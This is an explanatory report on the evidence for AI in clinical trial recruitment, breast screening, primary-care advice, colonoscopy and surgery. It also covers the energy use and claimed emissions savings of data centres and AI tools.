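Each patient in rentosertib's phase 3 trial will take the drug or a placebo for one year, but the main results will come about three years after the first patient starts. Recruitment will presumably take up much of the other two years. AI can help by searching medical records for people who meet a trial's entry conditions. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, tested this in a randomised trial published in 2025. Staff screened about 4,500 patients for a heart failure study, using a language model for half of them. They enrolled 35 people from that half and 19 from the other. If Insilico could recruit twice as fast, it might save up to a year, but the disease is rare, which limits how many patients a faster search can find.

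Simulated control groups could reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A model trained on past patients predicts how each participant would have fared on placebo, and some companies call this prediction a "digital twin". The cautious approach keeps a real, randomly assigned control group and uses the predictions to explain some of the differences between patients, so that the drug's effect stands out more clearly. If r is the correlation between the predictions and the actual results, then

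$$\text{patients needed} = (1 - r^2) \times \text{patients needed without predictions}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, a trial could enroll 240 patients instead of 320. The European Medicines Agency endorsed a method of this kind in 2022.

Replacing the control group entirely would reduce the number of patients needed even further, but it is much riskier, as the lung trials show. Control patients in the pamufetinib trial lost 63.6 ml of lung capacity in 26 weeks, or about 127 ml a year if the decline was steady. American patients on placebo in the nerandomilast trial lost 257.9 ml in a year. If a company had trained a model on the American patients and used it as the only control group for people like those in the pamufetinib trial, a useless drug would have seemed to save about 131 ml a year. That is almost exactly the benefit that American patients got from the higher dose of nerandomilast.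 The two trials enrolled different kinds of patient, and a good model would adjust for the differences that had been recorded, but random assignment also balances the ones nobody knows about.

AI might also detect a drug's effect earlier. Brainomix (2026), which sells software that measures scarring on lung scans, says its product found significant effects in a phase 2a trial of taladegib, another lung-fibrosis drug. Early trials could be shorter if scans show a change before a patient's breathing does. Regulators would first need evidence that changes on the scan predict how patients fare.

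Regulators have started to use AI themselves. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a language-model assistant that can summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. The following month, some employees told CNN that it had made up studies, so reviewers who use it have to check its work. Faster reviews can't save much time unless regulators also ask for less evidence, which has benefits and drawbacks. The FDA accepted Takeda's application for zasocitinib in September 2026 and plans to decide six months later, so even an instant review would have brought the drug to patients only half a year sooner, after about eleven years of work.

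## Does AI improve diagnosis, treatment and surgery?

Software that reads scans or advises doctors can reach patients much sooner than a new drug, and researchers have finished several large trials of it. The best results come from breast screening, where AI nearly halved the reading work without a clear change in the number of cancers missed. In general practice, language models have improved clinicians' notes, but nobody has shown that they make patients healthier. The evidence on robots that operate without a surgeon comes from operations on animal organs.

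### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) in Swedish screening, and breast radiologists are scarce. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the MASAI trial, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. Reading work fell by 44 per cent.

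That would not be worthwhile if the radiologists missed more cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Radiologists missed some of these when they were already visible at screening, while others grew quickly afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, so a good screening programme has few of them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women screened with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 of every 1,000 screened without it (93 cases).

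MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 per cent. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The true effect could therefore plausibly be anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, so AI passed. It would have failed if the limit had been 15 per cent. The trial didn't show that AI was better, because the confidence interval includes 1.

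AI did find more cancers at the screening itself. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity, the share of healthy women who correctly get a normal result, was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the extra cancers did not come at the price of more false alarms. The trial calculated sensitivity as

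$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

Given 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, these percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. AI therefore found 76 more cancers but prevented at most 11 interval cancers. Many of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and if so, those women benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treatment was unnecessary. The gain in sensitivity came from invasive cancers, which can spread, and not from cancers still confined to where they started. That makes unnecessary treatment less of a concern, but telling these two possibilities apart would require a count of the cancers found at the next screening.

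The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 compared with 59 in the control group, though numbers this small can easily differ by chance. Nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die. But a hospital that is short of radiologists only needs good evidence that AI can safely save their time, even if it hasn't been proven better. Several Swedish regions have already started to use it.

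### Three studies of advice from language models

A language model can comment on almost any illness, so it seems well suited to general practice. Two of the largest tests of this use took place at Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with about three years' training see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to a language model as the clinical officer writes them. The tool then shows a green tick if the model found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern or a red pop-up for a serious one, but the clinical officer still makes every decision.

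*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Independent doctors read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and helped analyse it.

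Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care or coming to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group.

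After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result reversed, and the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). Such a reversal can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. One Penda clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. Suppose treatment fails for 4 per cent of patients at one clinic and 1 per cent at another. If most of the AI group attends the first clinic and most of the control group attends the second, the AI group can have a higher failure rate overall even if AI reduces failures at both. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but its confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show that AI made any difference.

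*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered patients laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection. For 59 of the patients, doctors from a university and a teaching hospital judged the plans from written records alone.

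The table runs from measures based on paperwork to measures based on patients:

| Measure | Study | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, judged from notes | Korom and colleagues | 16 per cent fewer |
| Appropriate treatment plan, judged from notes | Agweyu and colleagues | Odds 71 per cent higher |
| Plans with an error, judged from records (59 patients) | Abaluck and colleagues | Down from 63 to 48 per cent |
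| Plans with an error, judged by the doctor who examined the same 59 patients | Abaluck and colleagues | Down from 93 to 90 per cent, within chance |
| Infections and anaemia missed, according to laboratory tests | Abaluck and colleagues | No clear change |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | Korom and colleagues | 3.8 per cent, against 4.3 without AI, within chance |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Agweyu and colleagues | Odds 23 per cent lower, within chance |

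### Why the measures disagree

AI Consult checks clinicians' notes, so we would expect the notes to improve. By the end of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote about 600 characters per visit and those without it about 490. The largest fall in errors, 32 per cent, was in taking the patient's history, where a reviewer depends most on what the clinician wrote down. Someone who sees only the notes can't easily distinguish better care from a fuller account of the same care. Treatment errors appeared to fall by 13 per cent when doctors marked the notes and by about 20 per cent when language models did. Korom and colleagues suggest that the notes may have shifted towards what language models rate highly, since another language model had been commenting on them.

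A written record also leaves out whatever the health worker failed to notice. In Kano, the on-site doctors had met the patients and could spot such gaps. But some of their disagreement with the university doctors was about priorities rather than facts, mostly over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often recommended that health workers treat it, and the university doctors thought this would do a lot of good. The on-site doctors valued it less, perhaps because it had little to do with the reason for the visit, or because they doubted that the patient would keep taking the tablets. The 59 patients also weren't typical, because the researchers had picked cases where the on-site doctor saw serious harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two versions.

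The on-site doctors were an imperfect standard. Of 49 patients whose blood tests showed anaemia, the doctors had ordered a test for only 4, no more than the health workers had before they read the model's comments. Judged against laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, the comments had mixed effects. They led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests, but also 27 more tests for anaemia, which found one case, and 15 more for urinary infections, which also found one.

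Patients' health matters most, but it is an insensitive measure of a tool's effect in general practice, where most people recover whatever the clinician does. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Bilal Mateen, one of the 2026 trial's senior researchers, calls the results "reassuring but also sobering". The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If AI instead reduced failures by 13 per cent, as it did treatment errors in the earlier study, they would fall from 20 to 17.4 per 1,000 patients. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 130,000 patients to detect that reliably.

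Patients' reports can also mislead. In the 2025 study, 12.3 per cent of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9 per cent of those who received an inappropriate one. Some patients apparently wanted a drug they didn't need and were satisfied once they got it.

Agweyu and colleagues point out that Penda's care was already good, which left less room for improvement. An older system of automatic reminders had helped to raise its compliance with national guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent. AI might therefore do more in weaker clinics, but the Nigerian results count against this. The on-site doctors there found errors in 64 per cent of the health workers' original plans, and the model's comments reduced that share by only about one percentage point.

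### Good advice, bad advice and what clinicians did with it

In Kano, health workers were almost as likely to follow a model's unhelpful suggestions as its helpful ones, although many people expect clinicians to filter out the unhelpful ones. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53 per cent would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the on-site doctor's, 35 per cent would have taken it further away, and the rest were unclear. The researchers' figures imply that health workers followed 37 per cent of the helpful suggestions and 34 per cent of the unhelpful ones. Yet they said after 95 per cent of visits that the model had helped them to give better care.

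In the Kenyan trial, the advice looked much better, but clinicians still used it poorly. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert, and rated 92 per cent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed it fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought the officers' decision was justified only 28 per cent of the time.

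The two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable. The Kenyan panel rated only the most serious alerts, while Abaluck and colleagues counted every suggestion, however minor, and used another language model, GPT-5, to classify them. Still, the ratings suggest different remedies. Penda would probably gain if its clinicians followed red alerts more often. If the health workers in Kano had followed every suggestion, they would have made nearly three times as many helpful changes, but also three times as many unhelpful ones.

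During the 2025 study, Penda got clinicians to act on more of the AI tool's warnings. In the first month, those with the tool left a serious warning unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about as often as colleagues whose warnings were switched off. Penda then sent in coaches, had respected colleagues explain the tool and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20 per cent, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4 per cent, which could have been chance, to 13 per cent. Clinicians also started to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared. The extra care made visits longer, with the typical visit lasting 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without it. In the 2026 trial, however, the typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

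These studies tested older models, so they are a limited guide to what AI can do now. Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly because it was fast enough to give feedback before the patient left the room. Abaluck and colleagues don't name the model they studied, but health workers used its advice in early 2025. Today's models would almost certainly give better advice from the same notes.

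One of the Nigerian experiments gives some idea of how much that would help. The researchers replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the on-site doctor's and asked the model for new comments. Its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, so missing information had been part of the problem. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the doctor's plan. Some of those may have come from poor reasoning, which a newer model could fix. But a newer model still can't examine a patient, so it depends on somebody to notice and report signs such as a swollen abdomen. People also left out symptoms in the British trial of medical chatbots.

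### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

AI can also advise doctors during a procedure. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, small growths that sometimes become cancer. AI software scans the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Doctors usually measure success by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn cancerous.

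In a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without it (cited in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The difference was much smaller for advanced growths, at 12.7 compared with 11.5 per cent. Doctors who use AI also remove 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. Removing these polyps adds laboratory work and anxiety but doesn't prevent cancer. The American Gastroenterological Association reviewed the evidence in 2025 and declined to recommend for or against the software, because nobody knew whether it reduced cancer or deaths. A large study called ACCEPT may answer that question, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*.

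Results outside formal trials have been less impressive. At Stanford, doctors found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of patients when they used AI and 41.8 per cent when they didn't, and the unit stopped using the software. A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), may help to explain this. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before they had AI and 39.5 per cent while they used it. Doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies did not improve with AI.

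A more serious worry is that doctors who get used to AI become worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before its introduction to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI. Zhou describes another study, which found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on.

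The study was not randomised, so something else that changed during those months may explain the fall in detection. One change in the mix of patients should have increased detection, because men are more likely to have adenomas and their share rose from 38 to 45 per cent. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more at centres that had started with higher rates, which they took to mean that even highly skilled doctors are affected. That pattern could also be partly luck, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

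*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after the software was removed. Among the less experienced, detection without AI rose from 31.9 per cent at the start to 36.3 per cent at the end, but the difference almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, because the doctors who had found the most polyps from the start did a larger share of the final colonoscopies. This group therefore showed no lasting gain from the AI either. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to rule out a modest change, and well over a year of extra practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

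The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured how doctors performed without AI during a period when they were still using it for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues removed the software altogether. Doctors might search less carefully while they expect help, then search carefully again once they know they won't get it. If so, the danger is greatest at a hospital that has AI in only some rooms, or whose system breaks down for a day.

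A temporary loss of attention could also make the software look better in trials than it is. If the same doctors treat both groups, working with AI may make them perform worse in the control group. A fall of 6 points, as in Poland, would account for most of the 8-point difference in the combined analysis. Zhou thinks this is hard to judge without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors in the control group were also using AI.

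### Robots in the operating theatre

In 2025, a Johns Hopkins University robot that had learned from videos of surgeons clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders from dead pigs without human control, and succeeded every time. This was an advance because the robot had to adapt to differences between the organs. But eight successes don't show that it is reliable, since a robot that failed one operation in ten would still have a 43 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Dead tissue also doesn't bleed or move with breathing, as a living patient's does.

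In July 2026, surgeons controlled humanoid robots from a distance to perform two operations on pigs, as Curl (2026) explains in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*. ABC News reported the operations in *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), and other headlines announced surgery without doctors present, which could be misread as meaning that no surgeons were involved. Controlling robots from a distance might one day bring a specialist to a remote hospital, but it doesn't reduce the number of surgeons needed.

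Hospitals already use many surgical robots as instruments that a surgeon controls. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, expects machines to take over individual tasks first. That would make it possible to test each task separately, with a surgeon ready to step in.

Software that guides surgeons, for instance by marking where it is safe to cut, would raise the same questions as AI for colonoscopy. It might help trainees but not experts, or make surgeons less watchful where the software flags nothing. Its errors could also do more harm, because a wrong line on the screen could lead to a cut that nobody can undo, while a doctor performing a colonoscopy can safely ignore a box drawn around a harmless fold of bowel.

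### Where does AI help most?

The case for AI is strongest in reading images, and better software is only part of the reason. A mammogram contains nearly everything a radiologist would use to decide whether to call a woman back, so the software and the radiologist work from nearly the same information. A suspicious image also leads to a clear next step, which is further tests. The AI in MASAI took over work that two people had been doing, which is a benefit even if it finds no extra cancers. In colonoscopy, by contrast, the doctor still has to do the whole procedure, and software can't mark a polyp that the camera never passes.

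General advice can fail at more points. The health worker has to notice and record the relevant details, the model has to interpret them correctly, and the health worker then has to recognise good advice and persuade the patient to act on it. An improvement in one step can be lost in the next.

Even so, AI advice could be very good value because it costs so little. The language model in the 2026 Kenyan trial cost 4 US cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is correct, the computing costs $8 for each failure prevented, not counting software and coaching. But the true effect might be zero or slightly harmful. A trial large enough to find out would cost far more than the computing, though clinics that already keep electronic records could run much of it by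 switching the tool on for some clinicians before others.

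## Can AI save more energy and emissions than it adds?

The language model in the Kenyan trial cost about 4 cents per patient, and only part of that paid for electricity. But the total electricity used for AI is large enough to matter to power grids and the climate. AI can also save energy. One official estimate is that existing AI tools could avoid four times the emissions that all the world's data centres produce, assuming far more factories, trucks and buildings use them than do today.

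### What data centres use

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026) was written for the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. It estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025. That was a little over 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and 17 per cent more than data centres used the year before. The report projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

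Electricity use is growing faster in data centres built mainly for AI than in data centres overall. It rose by 50 per cent in 2025 and should reach about 465 TWh in 2030, nearly half of the total for all data centres. The rest goes to ordinary computing such as email and banking, so attributing the whole total to AI would overstate its electricity use.

The IEA estimates that generating this electricity released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, excluding emissions from data centres' backup diesel generators. Spencer and colleagues expect about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2 per cent of the power sector's emissions. The effect is larger where data centres cluster. In the United States, they could account for 3.3 per cent of national emissions from burning fuel by 2035, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025).

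The projection to 2030 is fairly firm, because shortages of memory chips, transformers and gas turbines limit how fast anyone can build. It is much less certain after that, ranging from 700 to 1,700 TWh in 2035. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text answer, and people are doing more of both.

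### How AI saves energy

A power grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Operators forecast the next day's demand, wind and sunshine, then schedule other power stations to supply the rest. Since forecasts are imperfect, they keep some gas or coal plants running in reserve. At other times they have to turn off wind farms whose power the grid can't take, which is called curtailment. A model trained on past weather and output reduces forecast errors, so operators can hold less in reserve and waste less wind.

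AI can also help existing power lines carry more electricity. Current heats a wire, and a hot wire sags, so each line has a maximum load. Operators traditionally use a fixed limit that is safe in hot, still weather. With dynamic line rating, they measure conditions along the line and raise the limit when cold or wind cools the wire. Lines can typically carry 20 to 30 per cent more than their fixed limit for about 90 per cent of the year. The measuring doesn't require AI, but AI helps operators decide how to use the extra capacity, for instance whether to send more wind power down the line or bring in cheaper electricity from a neighbouring country.

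In a large building, software predicts how many people will come in and how warm the day will be, then adjusts the heating and cooling in advance. In a factory, a model learns from thousands of sensors which settings use the least fuel for the same output. Blast furnace operators can't see inside the furnace, so they may burn extra fuel to be safe. A good forecast of the furnace's temperature makes that extra fuel unnecessary.

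Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas. Accidental leaks make up about 20 per cent of the methane that oil and gas operations release, and most are easy to repair once found. AI can look for leaks in satellite images and sensor readings far faster than inspectors can with cameras, but crews still have to repair them.

### Results from systems in use

The two IEA reports describe many systems that companies already run. These are some of the clearest results:

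| Use | Where | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Wind forecasting | Chile | Forecasts up to 15 per cent more accurate than the previous standard, and less curtailment |
| Dynamic line rating | United States | $65 million saved in a year on one line |
| Dynamic line rating | Norway | €30 million saved by connecting a wind farm without upgrading the line |
| Control of heating and cooling | 250,000 buildings in eight European countries | 2 gigawatts of demand that can move to another time |
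| Blast furnace forecasting | Brazil | Less energy and lower emissions per tonne of iron |

Most of these are process measures, such as money, accuracy and spare capacity, which are only loosely related to the outcome that matters for the climate, tonnes of carbon dioxide. Moving 2 gigawatts of demand away from a busy hour can keep an inefficient power station switched off, but people may use just as much electricity overall. The savings on power lines may come more from the sensors than from AI. In an older, much-quoted example, Google DeepMind's forecasts raised the value of wind power by about 20 per cent because the owner could sell the electricity at better prices, not because the turbines produced more of it.

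The results also come mostly from companies that sell or bought the systems, and those with disappointing results have less reason to publish them. A randomised trial would be easier here than in medicine. A company with 250,000 buildings could switch the software on in a random half of them and compare the meter readings.

### The Widespread Adoption Case

The IEA estimated what such tools could do worldwide in its Widespread Adoption Case, which calculates the effect in 2035 if AI applications that already work somewhere spread across whole industries. The case assumes that companies overcome many of today's obstacles, including the shortage of data and digital skills in energy firms. It also allows for some limits. For example, poorer regions with few digital controls adopt less, and many old cars and homes never get the technology. The case excludes future inventions and any extra consumption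 that the savings might encourage.

Under these assumptions, AI would avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 4 per cent of the energy sector's emissions. The 2026 report estimates the potential energy savings at 13.5 exajoules, about as much as Indonesia uses in a year and 3 per cent of what the world's consumers use. Industry would provide more than half of that, 8 exajoules. The savings in any one place are modest, typically 2 to 6 per cent in heavy industries such as steel and cement, and around 10 per cent for heating and cooling in a well-equipped building. The total is large only because the case assumes that AI is widely used. For example, it assumes that 50 to 70 per cent of road freight fleets, depending on the country, use AI to plan their trips.

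The IEA made separate estimates for energy supply. Cutting curtailment by one percentage point worldwide would avoid about 120 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. Continuous monitoring for methane leaks, at sites that inspectors now visit once a quarter or less, would avoid the equivalent of about 60 million tonnes. Running coal and gas plants more efficiently could avoid 850 million tonnes.

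That last estimate needs care, because in the same calculation better maintenance also keeps old plants open four years longer, including 170 gigawatts of coal. The IEA sees an advantage in this, since a country that delays replacing a plant may avoid building another fossil-fuel plant that would run for decades. But if those coal plants ran half the time, they would emit roughly 700 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at about 0.95 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If wind and solar farms would otherwise have replaced them, those emissions would cancel most of the savings from higher efficiency.

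The IEA's Widespread Adoption Case is not a forecast, since the agency found "no existing momentum" that would bring adoption to the level it assumes. The IEA also warned that the effect could still be marginal in 2035. Spencer and colleagues include data centres' electricity demand in the agency's main long-term scenarios because they can count server shipments and track construction sites. They leave out the savings from AI because extrapolating from a few case studies to a whole industry involves much more guesswork.

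### How much of the saving would offset data centres?

If data centres emit 350 million tonnes in 2035 and AI tools could save up to 1,400 million, the tools need to deliver a quarter of that potential saving to break even. The IEA's *AI and climate change*, a web page based on its 2025 report, also gives a four-to-one ratio of potential savings to data centre emissions, while the report itself gives nearly five to one. In the agency's highest-growth case, data centres would emit about 500 million tonnes, and the tools would need to deliver 36 per cent of the potential saving.

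Part of the saving may disappear through a rebound effect, which happens when efficiency makes something cheaper and people respond by using more of it. If r is the fraction of the saving lost in this way, S the full potential saving and D the emissions of data centres, the share of the potential that the tools must deliver is

$$a = \frac{D}{S\,(1-r)}$$

| Saving lost to rebound | Share needed if data centres emit 350 million tonnes | Share needed if they emit 500 million tonnes |
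|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 36% |
| A quarter | 33% | 48% |
| Half | 50% | 71% |
| Three quarters | 100% | Out of reach |

These shares attribute all data-centre emissions to AI. If AI causes half of them, the shares halve, and even the last one becomes achievable, at 71 per cent.

Even a quarter may be hard to reach. For industry, the IEA's own break-even point means using AI tools across about a third of heavy industry, a quarter of high-technology manufacturing and 15 per cent of other light industry. In 2025, fewer than 20 per cent of industrial companies had introduced any AI tools, and a company that has introduced one may use it in only a single plant. Power grids show a similar pattern. Among grid operators the agency surveyed in 13 countries, nearly 70 per cent used AI to plan maintenance, but only 23 per cent used it in real-time operation, where the IEA expects the largest gains.

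### Rebound effects and economic growth

How drivers respond to fuel prices gives a rough idea of how large a simple rebound might be. According to the IEA, a 10 per cent fall in the price of petrol or diesel raises consumption by 1 to 3 per cent. If AI cut the fuel that trucks need per kilometre by 10 per cent, and hauliers responded as they would to cheaper fuel, they would drive 1 to 3 per cent further and lose roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the saving. The break-even share would then rise from 25 per cent to between 28 and 36 per cent, which is harder to reach but still possible.

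Self-driving cars could produce a much larger rebound, because they make travel more pleasant as well as cheaper. Smoother driving and better routes could cut a car's fuel use by over 20 per cent. But if people switch to self-driving cars from buses and trains, the total distance driven will rise, and a 25 per cent increase would cancel a 20 per cent saving (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Oil companies also use AI to find and produce oil more cheaply. The IEA calculated that a $10 fall in the price of a barrel of oil would raise global emissions by the amount that 20 million cars emit, though the $10 was an illustration, not a prediction of AI's effect.

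The largest effect could come from economic growth. If AI makes workers more productive, people will have more money and spend some of it on travel, larger homes and manufactured goods. Using a model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Spencer and colleagues estimate that AI could raise the world's income in 2035 by 1.3 to 3.8 per cent and its energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6 per cent. Demand grows less than income because the gains are greatest in rich countries and in office work, which uses little energy. The increase in demand would be between 6 and 19 exajoules, compared with a potential saving of 13.5 exajoules.

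Spencer and colleagues don't add these numbers up, because some are much less certain than others. The numbers also measure slightly different things, since the growth estimate includes energy lost in power stations and the savings estimate doesn't. Even a crude sum leaves it unclear whether AI would save energy overall or add to its use. Data centres would use 2.5 to 6 exajoules in 2035. With every tool in use, AI would save about 5 exajoules overall if growth were low and data centres few, but add about 12 if growth were high and data centres many.

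Extra energy demand from growth differs from waste because some of it powers things people want, such as a family's first air conditioner. How much it harms the climate depends on where the energy comes from. Spencer and colleagues find that energy policy and technology will affect future demand far more than any growth caused by AI.

### New batteries, materials and power sources

The Widespread Adoption Case excludes discoveries, which might eventually matter more than efficiency. AI has made it much faster to predict which materials are worth making. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, working with Microsoft, used AI to predict the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard physics calculation. The researchers made one material that might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70 per cent, and ran a small prototype battery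 with it. In April 2026, Spencer and colleagues still described it as a candidate. A commercial battery would have to survive years of charging and be cheap to manufacture.

Google DeepMind made predictions on a much larger scale, announcing in November 2023 that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. Stability means only that a crystal shouldn't fall apart into other substances, not that anyone knows how to make it or has a use for it. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many contained scarce radioactive elements, which would make them impractical for uses such as batteries.

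The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, tried to automate the next step. Its robots mixed and heated powders, used X-rays to identify the product and chose a new recipe if the first one failed. The lab's creators reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, in a paper published on the same day as GNoME's. A group including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials.

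Much of their objection was about how atoms are arranged. The predicted structures had different metals in a regular pattern, but in real crystals similar metals often occupy the same positions at random. The two arrangements can give X-ray patterns that are hard to tell apart. The critics thought that about two thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably known compounds with disordered structures. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. The robots made real substances without help, which is useful, but their count of discoveries depended on software that was weakest at identifying what they had made. Neither GNoME nor the A-Lab has yet produced a material in wide commercial use.

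In fusion research, AI can help control the reactor. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms in a plasma, a gas so hot that magnets have to hold it away from the reactor walls. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in simulation and then used it to run the 19 magnetic coils of a real reactor in Lausanne, holding the plasma in several shapes. In 2024, a team led from Princeton used AI at a reactor in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it. Both reactors are research machines that generate no electricity, and no fusion plant anywhere sells power. Better control removes one obstacle, but others remain, such as building walls that can withstand years of radiation.

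Geothermal energy, which uses heat from underground, is closer to commercial use. Drilling is expensive, and many promising sites have no hot springs to mark them. The American company Zanskar uses AI to combine geological data and choose where to drill. In December 2025 it announced that drilling had confirmed a hidden hot reservoir in Nevada, but a power station there would take several more years. It already sells electricity from an older plant in New Mexico, which it bought and improved with a new well.

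Mining companies use AI in a similar way to look for metals needed for electric cars and power lines. At Mingomba in Zambia, KoBold Metals used it to choose which test holes would reveal the most about a large copper deposit a kilometre down. Geologists had already discovered the deposit in the 1970s, but AI helped KoBold measure it with less drilling.

### A net help or a certain new load?

People who expect AI to be a net help to the climate can point out that the break-even share is low and that the IEA counted only tools that already exist. Semafor's *AI has potential to cut carbon emissions, IEA says* (2025) reports research with a higher estimate of billions of tons of carbon saved a year by 2035. That estimate includes advances such as better batteries and AI-designed proteins that replace some meat and dairy. Technology companies also help pay for clean power. They signed about 40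 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, and they have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, though the first is not expected to open until around 2030.

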